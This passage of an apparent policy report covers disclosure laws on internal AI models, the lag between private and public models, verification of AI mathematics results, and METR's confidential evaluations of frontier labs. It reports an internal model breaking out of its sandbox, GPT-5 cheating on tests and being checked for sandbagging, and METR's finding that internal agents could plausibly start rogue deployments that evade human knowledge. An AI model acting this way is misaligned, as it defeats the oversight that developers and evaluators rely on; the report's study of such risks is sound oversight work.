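The European rules are harder to interpret. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. They also cite a recital, a passage that guides interpretation of the law, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to work. If they are right about the recital, many purely internal models should need a report, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that officials won't get detailed reports on such models. Nobody has tested this reading, and EU law may not apply anyway to a model that staff use only in California.

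A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would leave a larger gap. It would ban companies from deploying models that break its rules, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a model used only inside the company.

OpenAI may well have discovered the problems with its paused model, withdrawn it, retrained it and given it back to staff between two quarterly filings. A summary could be accurate when OpenAI sent it and out of date a month later. The European Code handles this better in principle, because a company must update its report when a model gets additional tools or more computing power to work with that materially changes what it can do. But the company itself judges whether a change is material, and a long series of small changes may never seem material.

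New York has done the most to reduce the information gap. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement developers file for the state's register names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The statement must also include anything else the regulator requires, which apparently could include a list of internal models. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office enforcing the law can also issue binding rules, and Transformer suggests that these might specify what a summary must contain.

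New York may share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's statute lists the reports that the state can share, including incident reports and reports from employees, but the list omits the internal-use summaries, although Kwon and Casper write that California may share them too. From 2028, New York's regulator must also produce an annual report for the governor and leading legislators with any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which might eventually include something about internal use.

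Illinois's SB 315 will come closest to an outside check on what companies claim. From January 2028, it will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are adequate.

### What a useful report would contain

The laws require summaries but barely specify what they should contain. Charnock and colleagues list questions for companies to answer, and they discuss the reasons a company might give for refusing.

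| Subject | What the company would report | Likely objections | Answer from Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are stronger, their scores on tests of AI research skill, and their share of internal computing | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up, and testing is a burden | Tell regulators first and publish later, give rounded figures, and test at major updates or every 90 days |
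| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works, and the answers may look bad | Publish a general summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors its models, how it tries to defeat its own monitoring, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behavior | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid the monitoring | Publish how the company trains models to behave well, and share details of the monitoring privately |
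| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and what happens after worrying behavior | Bad answers harm the company's reputation, so it may stop looking for problems | Let outsiders review the company in confidence, since the law already requires some of this |

They recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. A company that finds the whole list too much should start with four items: the behavior it watches for and how it plans to respond, where its internal models outperform its public ones, its safety measures, and the share of changes to its training process that human experts review.

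OpenAI's account of the paused model covers part of this list well, describing the bad behavior, the response and the new safeguards in more detail than either state requires. But it gives only two examples of how the model's abilities differed from those of public models, the geometry result and the contest entry, and it omits how many changes to OpenAI's training process a person checks. That number is probably the most valuable item on the list because, unlike a figure for code written by AI, it would show whether people still supervise the work that shapes the next model.

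Charnock and colleagues answer the objection about reputation least well. They concede that even a confidential report may lead a regulator to find the company's practices inadequate, but reply that companies benefit from finding problems early, which is true of companies that want to find them. A company that prefers not to look can still file a clean report, and requiring more disclosure may make companies less willing to look.

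*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single format that would satisfy California, New York and the European Code, to make the filings easier to produce and compare. Reports would generally cover only a company's most capable or riskiest internal model. Whenever staff started using a substantially stronger or riskier one, the company would have to write a new report arguing that the model is safe to use. Reports would then be prompted by changes in risk, whereas a quarterly report can come weeks later. Information about threats from the company's own employees would go mainly to regulators, in confidence.

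A better format would still leave regulators relying on the company's word. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks, but they think it has little reason to, because a written record could be used against it later. That threat works only if someone eventually finds out the truth, through an accident, a leak or an inspection. They therefore want outsiders to examine the models as well, and point to METR, which gained access to the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report in May 2026.

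## Unreleased capabilities: dating the gap between private and public models

Outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps private, so they estimate how far ahead of public models it is mainly from dates. If they know when staff first used the model, they can measure the disclosure lag, which is the time from then until the public learns about it, and the release lag, which is the time until anyone can use it.

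Companies rarely publish the date a model becomes available internally. Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, which became available internally on February 24, 2026 and was disclosed on April 7, a disclosure lag of 42 days. Maheshwari and colleagues more cautiously write "at least six weeks", which is right because some employees must have worked with the model before February 24 to train and review it. The release lag has no end date because Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners.

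Outsiders who don't know the starting date can work backward from a published result. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra. Customers could use Astra from September 3, so its release lag was at least 33 days. The true lag is longer, because the model solved the problems and people prepared the results before August 1.

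Both methods assume that the public eventually gets the same model that staff had, which isn't always true. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found that OpenAI's final o3 model did worse than a preview version it had tested earlier. Anyone who dated the gap from that preview would have counted it as closed on the day o3 came out, even though part of it remained.

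### The dated cases

| Model | Earliest dated use or result | Public disclosure | General release | Known lead over the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Still months away in late August 2025, according to AI Frontiers | Several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None, partners only | At least 42 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model, later paused | May 2026 | May 2026 | Still unreleased on July 20 | About two months or more |
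| GPT-6 Astra | August 1, 2026 | August 1, 2026, or earlier | September 3, 2026 | At least 33 days |
| Research version of Claude | August 2026 | August 2026 | Unclear, since Anthropic didn't name the version | Unknown |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 1, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | No date given by October 6 | At least 35 days |
| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | Early October 2026 | November 20, 2026 | Unclear, since the announcement didn't name the version | Unknown, possibly none |

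The two lags can differ greatly. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are written for high school students. An OpenAI researcher, whose post the blogger Willison reproduced, wrote that people at a frontier company usually know where capabilities stand "months before anyone else", but that this result was brand new and had surprised many of his colleagues. The public learned about the model almost immediately but waited months to use anything like it.

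When GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, it was already less capable than one of OpenAI's unreleased models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began using its mathematics model on September 1, two days before Astra's release, and described it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

The same model apparently produced the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it was working to release the model but didn't name it or give a date, which makes the release lag hard to determine. The lag was about 11 weeks if the model was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, and longer if it wasn't, but readers of the manuscripts had no way to tell which.

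The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of a gap than it first seems, because the model used may have been public. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. Exame described the model as a research version, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's announcement did not state which Claude he had used. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, with Claude Fable 5. That model was already on general release. ETV Bharat reports that mathematicians solved five open problems with Meta's Muse Spark in an ordinary chat window.

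### What a lead is worth

Dates give the gap in weeks, but most people who ask about it want to know how much more the private model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, allows a rough conversion. It combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and the best public score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If private models improve at the same pace, then

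gap in points = 15 × lead in years

A six-week lead is worth 15 × 6/52, or about 1.7 points, and a six-month lead is worth 7.5.

If progress inside the company is twice as fast, at 30 points a year, the same two leads are worth about 3.5 and 15 points. Companies take this possibility seriously. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

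If a company's progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year but it kept releasing models six weeks late, its public models would soon improve by 30 points a year too, and outsiders would notice. The lag has to grow for the public frontier to keep rising by only 15 points a year. Starting from no gap, the private frontier would be 15 points ahead after one year, and the best public model would match what the company had six months earlier. After two years, the gap would be 30 points and the lag a full year. Steadily lengthening release lags would therefore be a better warning of hidden acceleration than one long lag.

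These sums are only illustrative, because the formula spreads progress evenly over the year while models improve in jumps. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap over its previous best model, with gains above the earlier trend, so the gap during those six weeks was probably more than 1.7 points. An average over many skills is also a poor measure of a model that is unusually strong in one of them. OpenAI's mathematics model might be far ahead of Astra in number theory but only slightly ahead in law.

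### Why public trackers run late

A model can be placed on the Epoch index only if someone runs it on benchmarks. METR's time-horizon chart shows the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time, so METR or the developer has to run the model on the tasks. Both trends therefore omit unreleased models unless their developers grant access or publish scores.

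Released models enter the public record late. If every company waits equally long before release, a chart that plots models by release date shows roughly the right pace of progress but dates each capability too late. If companies wait longer each year, the chart also understates the pace. METR's May 2026 report found that counting unreleased models raised the estimated pace of progress.

Companies can draw the fuller curve themselves. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, separate from the public leaderboard, and used it to compare Mythos Preview with its earlier models. But even companies may run out of useful tests, because once models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, a much better model can score only slightly higher. OpenAI gave its mathematics model about 4,000 problems after its existing benchmarks in the subject had saturated, according to Free Press Journal's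 *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

### Which results outsiders have checked

Mathematics is unusual because outsiders can check what a private model produced without access to the model. Many of the recent results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

| Result | Outside checking |
|---|---|
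| Olympiad problems, July 2025 | Three former olympiad winners graded OpenAI's answers at 35 points out of 42 |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Experts judged at least five of OpenAI's ten attempts likely correct and one wrong |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | Two outside specialists examined the paper on short notice, and the Lean version passed a standard checking tool |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September 2026 | At least one outside mathematician speaks of the problem as solved, but press reports still call it a claim |
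| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | About 42% of the main results have Lean versions, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof |

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, too much for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. They started from the specialist-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output file. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the Mathlib statement. The volunteers then ran several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, on an inert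 copy so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere. The checkers accepted the proof.

An error is now very unlikely, but few people understand the argument yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Texas Public Radio's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, expects the path to real understanding to be "long and difficult".

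OpenAI's manuscripts are less well verified. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described them as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One day after publication, OpenAI removed three manuscripts over a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The withdrawals suggest that public checking works, but they don't establish the error rate among results that nobody has yet examined closely.

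OpenAI's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems, show that confidence in a result can be misplaced. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* notes that OpenAI had previously been confident about the attempt now judged incorrect.

### What a correct proof leaves open

A correct proof can still be poor evidence of what a model can do. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the website listing those problems replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The proof checker Lean would not have caught the mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the result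 is new.

Outsiders also have to trust the company about how the model reached its answer. OpenAI said that nearly all the October manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts, although its advisory group had asked AI companies to do so. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Sutherland isn't skeptical of every AI result. He checked the Riemann proof on his own computer and called its announcement "a day for celebration", according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. He could check that proof without access to Claude, but he had no comparable way to check how much human help a model had received.

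Published successes are an even weaker guide to reliability. Dividing OpenAI's 372 groups of results by the 4,000 problems it posed does not give the model a success rate of 9%, because OpenAI published only what it considered significant, and one group can contain several related results. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no count of failures for the ten results of August.

The cost of each solution also can't be worked out without knowing how often the model failed. OpenAI said the tokens behind the August results cost roughly $2,000, which Willison took to mean $2,000 per problem. Each solution then cost $2,000 if the model solved every problem it tried, but $40,000 if it solved one in 20. Costs also vary widely between projects. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios, for its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe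 how fluids move, can break down. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites a figure of $15 million from the Guardian. The October results needed only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each on average, so any one of these projects is a poor guide to what the model costs to use.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about failure in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic published detailed transcripts and reported that the two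 sessions used 31 million output tokens. It also wrote that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. Three months later its own employee had a full proof, although he may have used quite different techniques, so even people inside a frontier company can misjudge how close a breakthrough is.

These proofs reveal little about how dangerous the models are. The OpenAI model that disproved a famous geometry conjecture in May also broke out of its sandbox, which no one could have guessed from reading the proof. Companies have good reason not to publish equally complete demonstrations of hacking or weapons design, so outsiders get their best evidence of capabilities from mathematics, where misuse matters least.

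### Does competition keep the gap short?

A company that holds back a better model risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. It also needs revenue to cover its enormous computing bills, and its lead may be worthless once a competitor catches up. On this view, competition forces companies to release their models early, which should keep the gap between private and public models to a few weeks or months.

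The table gives this view some support. None of the known leads approaches a year, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after Astra. Rivalry also seems to have sped up the Navier–Stokes announcement. OpenAI began using its new model on the problem after its researchers heard rumors that others had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Institute offers $1 million each. It announced a result a week after starting. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster posted their result the night before OpenAI's announcement and alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied the rumors about the proof's origins, though its solution followed a similar method.

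But OpenAI announced the proof without releasing the model, which was still unavailable a month later. Companies have a competitive incentive to show that they are ahead, and they can do so without letting anyone use their best systems. Business considerations can also delay an announcement. Alpöge found the Riemann proof on November 15, asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, and published it on November 20, the day after the company's shares began trading.

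Competition can even lengthen the gap if a company keeps a model that speeds up AI research away from its rivals, as Stix and colleagues and AI Frontiers both warned in 2025. None of the cases in the table clearly shows this. Some employees of AI companies also say that certain unreleased models are too dangerous to release, and market pressure to release them would have to overcome those fears.

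The table also makes gaps look shorter than they are. Most of its leads are minimums, and several were still growing on the last known date. It includes only models that a company chose to mention, usually because they had done something impressive, so a model that staff had used quietly for a year would not appear.

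## Evaluations under confidentiality agreements: what evaluators saw and could publish

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it still had not released in early November. Outsiders know this from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Evaluators usually get that kind of access only after signing a confidentiality agreement, which limits what they may reveal. Companies often also reserve the right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. METR's work is a good guide to how these contracts operate because METR often describes its terms alongside its findings.

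### What the terms decide

An evaluator's access determines which questions they can answer. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model can measure its skills, but can't find out how the company's staff use it or whether a stronger model exists. Some evaluators also get the model's raw chain of thought, which can reveal that it cheated on a test or failed one on purpose.

The less time evaluators have, the less they can correct their first impressions. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR revised its view of what might slow the company's progress several times as it received more detailed information. If it had had only three working days, as UK AISI did with Claude Opus 4.6, it would have left with its first view.

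Payment is a smaller problem for METR than for a commercial auditor. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It does accept free access and tokens from the companies, which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Access matters more than money because METR can get an unreleased model only from its developer. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, 12 of them written in partnership with the developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, so METR could test them without permission.

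A right of redaction lets a company remove passages from an evaluator's report, while a right of approval lets it block the whole report. An evaluator who knows the company can block the report may soften the text before the company reads it. Some contracts also let the evaluator tell readers that material was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. If the contract doesn't allow this, readers can't tell whether a report with little evidence never had more or had it redacted.

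| METR's work | What METR saw beyond public material | How the text reached the public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model before release, its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | After a review by OpenAI, with some passages removed |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | An internal review, some monitoring results, and details of a staff survey | In two versions, before and after Anthropic's planned corrections |
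| Four-company pilot, May 2026 | The strongest internal models and non-public information about their use | Without company approval, though each company could redact its own information or leave |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Training data, scores of unreleased models, and about 15 interviews | After Anthropic removed the non-public information it chose to remove |

### GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 to judge whether the model, or others in the near future, might escape human control with catastrophic results. A model that does badly on purpose in such a test can appear safer than it is, so METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating.

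METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", a new set of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato, commenting on METR's behalf on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the public version left out details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that a company review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

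The cuts were modest, but the checklist was the part of the evaluation that readers could least verify for themselves. Although anyone could run new tests of GPT-5's skills once it was on sale, outsiders couldn't test OpenAI's answers to the checklist, and readers didn't have the exact questions.

An evaluation tied to a release also misses whatever else the company is using privately at the time. In a November progress report, METR (2025) announced that it would start assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public assessments of the industry.

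### Reviewing a company's own argument

METR also reviews arguments that companies write themselves, such as Anthropic's periodic reports on the risks from its models, including the models its staff use internally. The reviewer starts from the company's evidence and looks for weaknesses, so it may never ask about evidence the company left out of both the public and private versions.

Such reviews help readers judge redactions, because a gap in the text doesn't show whether something important is missing. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models and found the redactions accurately marked and, on balance, justified. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property. METR accepted that label overall, although one of the four passages was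 only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added "operational security". METR concluded, with a qualification about one passage, that disclosing the five would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one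 missing answer as a "no". In earlier research, METR had found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

METR's more basic objection to Anthropic's argument was that Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, when a model could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before that point.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is reasonable evidence because the model had many thousands of outside users, some of whom would probably have noticed. If only Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model, METR could not have counted the lack of reports as evidence, and would have had much less reason to accept the low risk estimate despite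 the weak survey.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the private material for this review included an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. Publishing both was a good decision, because readers of the update alone would have seen a better argument than the one Anthropic first made and might never have learned about the miscounted answer.

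### The four-company pilot

In spring 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast each company was progressing. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission.

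METR organized the evidence by which harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards (opportunity). Evidence came from METR's tests, the companies, and an exercise in which testers attacked safeguards from inside Anthropic.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. No outsider could have reached the report's conclusion from public models, because it depended on how each company monitored its own agents.

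The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits after their comments. This was an improvement on earlier contracts, some of which had required METR to submit reports for approval.

The companies could still remove or disguise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that several interesting details were removed without notice. The absence of a redaction note therefore doesn't mean that nothing was removed, only that METR didn't consider any missing information crucial.

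Each company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Some invented numbers illustrate the problem with this. Suppose 100 companies enter an evaluation and 20 of them get a bad result. Half of those 20 withdraw unseen, and every company with a good result stays. The public then sees 90 results, 10 of them bad, so the failure rate appears to be 11% when it is really 20%. In general, if a share *b* of companies get a bad result and a share *w* of those withdraw, then

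published failure rate = *b*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *bw*)

If every company with a bad result withdraws, the published rate is zero, however high the true rate is.

An evaluator could undo much of this damage by announcing how many companies started. If readers knew that 100 had started and 10 had left, they could work out that the true rate was between 10% and 20%, even without knowing which companies left or why. METR's report covers four companies and contains no sign that a fifth joined and withdrew, but a silent exit is meant to keep readers from knowing.

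METR offered the option to exit because it depends on good relationships with the companies, and it admits that this dependence affected smaller decisions too. It objected to relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant to the risk, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader who commented on the summary wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That fairly describes a voluntary system, although without the option to exit, some of the four companies might have refused to take part, and the public would have learned less.

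### How fast Anthropic is improving

METR's next assessment examined a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR figures on training methods and computing power, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

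The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 23 months. The confidence interval puts that figure between 18 and 34 months.

The result is quite sensitive to choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives produced estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other companies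 could be misleading.

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution: the index favors tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

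Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is noticeably higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace is otherwise unchanged. The internal models' scores make that argument very hard to defend.

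METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet replace them.

In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

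METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would slow Anthropic down within 12 months. It found no good evidence of any, but was not confident in that finding.

### The private version of a public report

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." METR could compare this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been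 more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it left out nearly all of the company's uncertainty. METR judged that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have worked this out and would have had no reason to suspect it.

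### Should the public see the evidence?

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on the company's research speed. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR replaced even the detailed description of the data it saw with a summary.

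The public version contains a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, though METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the information it had agreed to remove.

The gaps affect some findings more than others. The public version gives the 1.9 estimate with its interval and the reasons to doubt it, so an outside statistician has some basis for challenging it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so readers have little beyond METR's conclusion on that question. Yet METR had repeatedly changed its mind about bottlenecks, and that question bears most directly on what happens next.

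Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what drives the speedup is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing, and said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

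METR is concerned that the public now has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one, but METR's description doesn't clearly support that. Other experts might have found the case stronger or weaker after reading the same evidence.

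McCandlish is probably right about the most sensitive details. If Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, a public explanation would help every rival within days. His argument is weaker as a reason to withhold the evidence from everyone except METR. A second group of evaluators, under the same contract, could check METR's interpretation without revealing anything to a competitor. Congress could also read the full report, and thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

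Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it published its prospectus a week before the report came out and listed its shares two weeks after. Anthropic, which had the most to gain or lose, chose what the public would see, and only it and METR know how well the stated reason fits each redaction. This doesn't show that Anthropic redacted anything in bad faith.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

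An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to that of its staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that it had given six METR employees this status. They have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the study of research speed, which began well before it.

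The publication terms are considerably better than those of the November report. The embedded team may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic made the November redactions because the information might help other developers go faster, and CNA's list of what can be redacted doesn't include that category. If the list is close to complete, METR could publish much more of a similar study in future. It will be clearer whether these terms hold when the team first writes a report that embarrasses Anthropic.

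Working on Anthropic's machines may also reduce security risks, because METR, a small non-profit, can examine sensitive data without storing all of it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

An embedded evaluator still needs the company's goodwill, perhaps more than a visiting one does, because Anthropic controls the building and the accounts. Six people who work alongside its staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. But they will also notice more, because they can come across problems the company hadn't thought to mention, while a visiting evaluator has to know what to request.

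OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he also supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI had already given METR its strongest internal model for the four-company pilot, but that assessment covered only one month. A standing team could track later changes to models and safeguards.

### Government testers and compulsory audits

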